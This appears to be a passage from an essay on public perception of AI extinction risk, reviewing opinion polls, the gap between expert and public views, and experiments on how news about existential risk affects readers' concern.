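Later polls also suggest that few people had absorbed a fear of extinction from the earlier coverage. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, began surveying the public in December 2022. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that an early result was about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. It put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in 2024 and got 9%. The Observatory's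 American figure has since risen to 24%.

A low unprompted figure does not mean that people reject the idea. When YouGov showed Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 17% picked AI. The pattern was reversed for climate change, which 58% named unprompted and 38% picked from the list. Rethink Priorities speculated that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may keep quiet because they think it sounds silly. The second explanation would fit the complaint that Terminator pictures made the subject look ridiculous.

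YouGov also found that a brief mention of alarming language made no obvious difference. After a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, it asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. The poll had first asked about the pause, in a question that mentioned "profound risks". YouGov then repeated the poll without that question, and concern hardly changed. In the second version, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought it impossible.

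Researchers have since compared the public with experts by asking each group for its own opinion. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and compared their views with those of AI experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to judge possible effects of AI, such as creating jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Such a gap shows that the two groups disagree, but it doesn't show whether the public is mistaken about what experts think.

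Even researchers who study the gap between public and expert views can misreport what experts believe. Brauner and colleagues write that a third of the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey considered superintelligence bad or extremely bad. The figure was actually the average probability, 31%, that respondents gave to such an outcome. The Sophos blog had made the same error ten years earlier. If researchers can misread the survey, newspaper readers who knew it only from a headline probably did no better.

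It is too late to find out what readers in 2014 thought experts believed, but measuring what people think experts believe now would be easy. A pollster could ask people to guess how many out of 100 AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and compare the guesses with the 38 in the 2023 survey. An experimenter could ask the same question of people who had read an article with paired quotations, a one-sided article or no article.

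### What AI risk messages do to readers

Experiments with AI risk messages have likewise measured people's own concern. The largest study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines and opening passages about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets differed in content more than in tone.

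Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on five-point scales in two of the experiments. A ten-point version of the question gave a weaker result, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and people still thought those harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

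This is evidence against one of the sceptics' main objections, that talk of a machine takeover distracts from harms that are already happening. It covers only what individuals worry about straight after reading, so editors and governments could still neglect present harms if existential risk took up their time. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, from feelings about AI to willingness to sign a petition, but the ones they describe do not include beliefs about experts.

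The Existential Risk Observatory tested real news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50 that each saw one item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. There was no comparison group, so some people may have raised their answers because they guessed what the Observatory wanted. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it higher.

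Neither of these experiments paired a warning with a reply. Two smaller studies came closer, with opposite results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a 2026 Harvard event at which Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Among 89 people who answered before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares wrote the study themselves, and Soares had much more time to make his case than a newspaper quotation allows.

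The other study is an informal poll of about 570 Americans, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, read an argument that AI was dangerous, then estimated the chance again. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same, although many of those who lowered them called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts left out the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall.

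An informal poll of forty people is weak evidence, but its result fits Rapp's suggestion, in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, that people who meet two opposed claims may simply prefer the more comforting one. If readers of AI stories did the same, pairing a warner with a dismisser would have reduced fear, as the warners complained. The Harvard audience shows that such pairing does not always reduce fear.

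In the main round, AI Impacts tested ten arguments on 500 people, along with a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. Average estimates rose by only 1.3 percentage points after the real arguments. Much of the change was probably noise, since the dummy did about as well as several of the real arguments and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

The argument from expert opinion, which people who warn about AI use constantly, did worst of those tested. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Their own estimates beforehand had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so one commenter suggested that the expert figure had lowered their estimates towards 5%. This result could also be chance, since only about 45 people read each argument. But if the commenter is right, reporting what researchers believed would have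 reassured more of these participants than it frightened, because most of them started above 5%.
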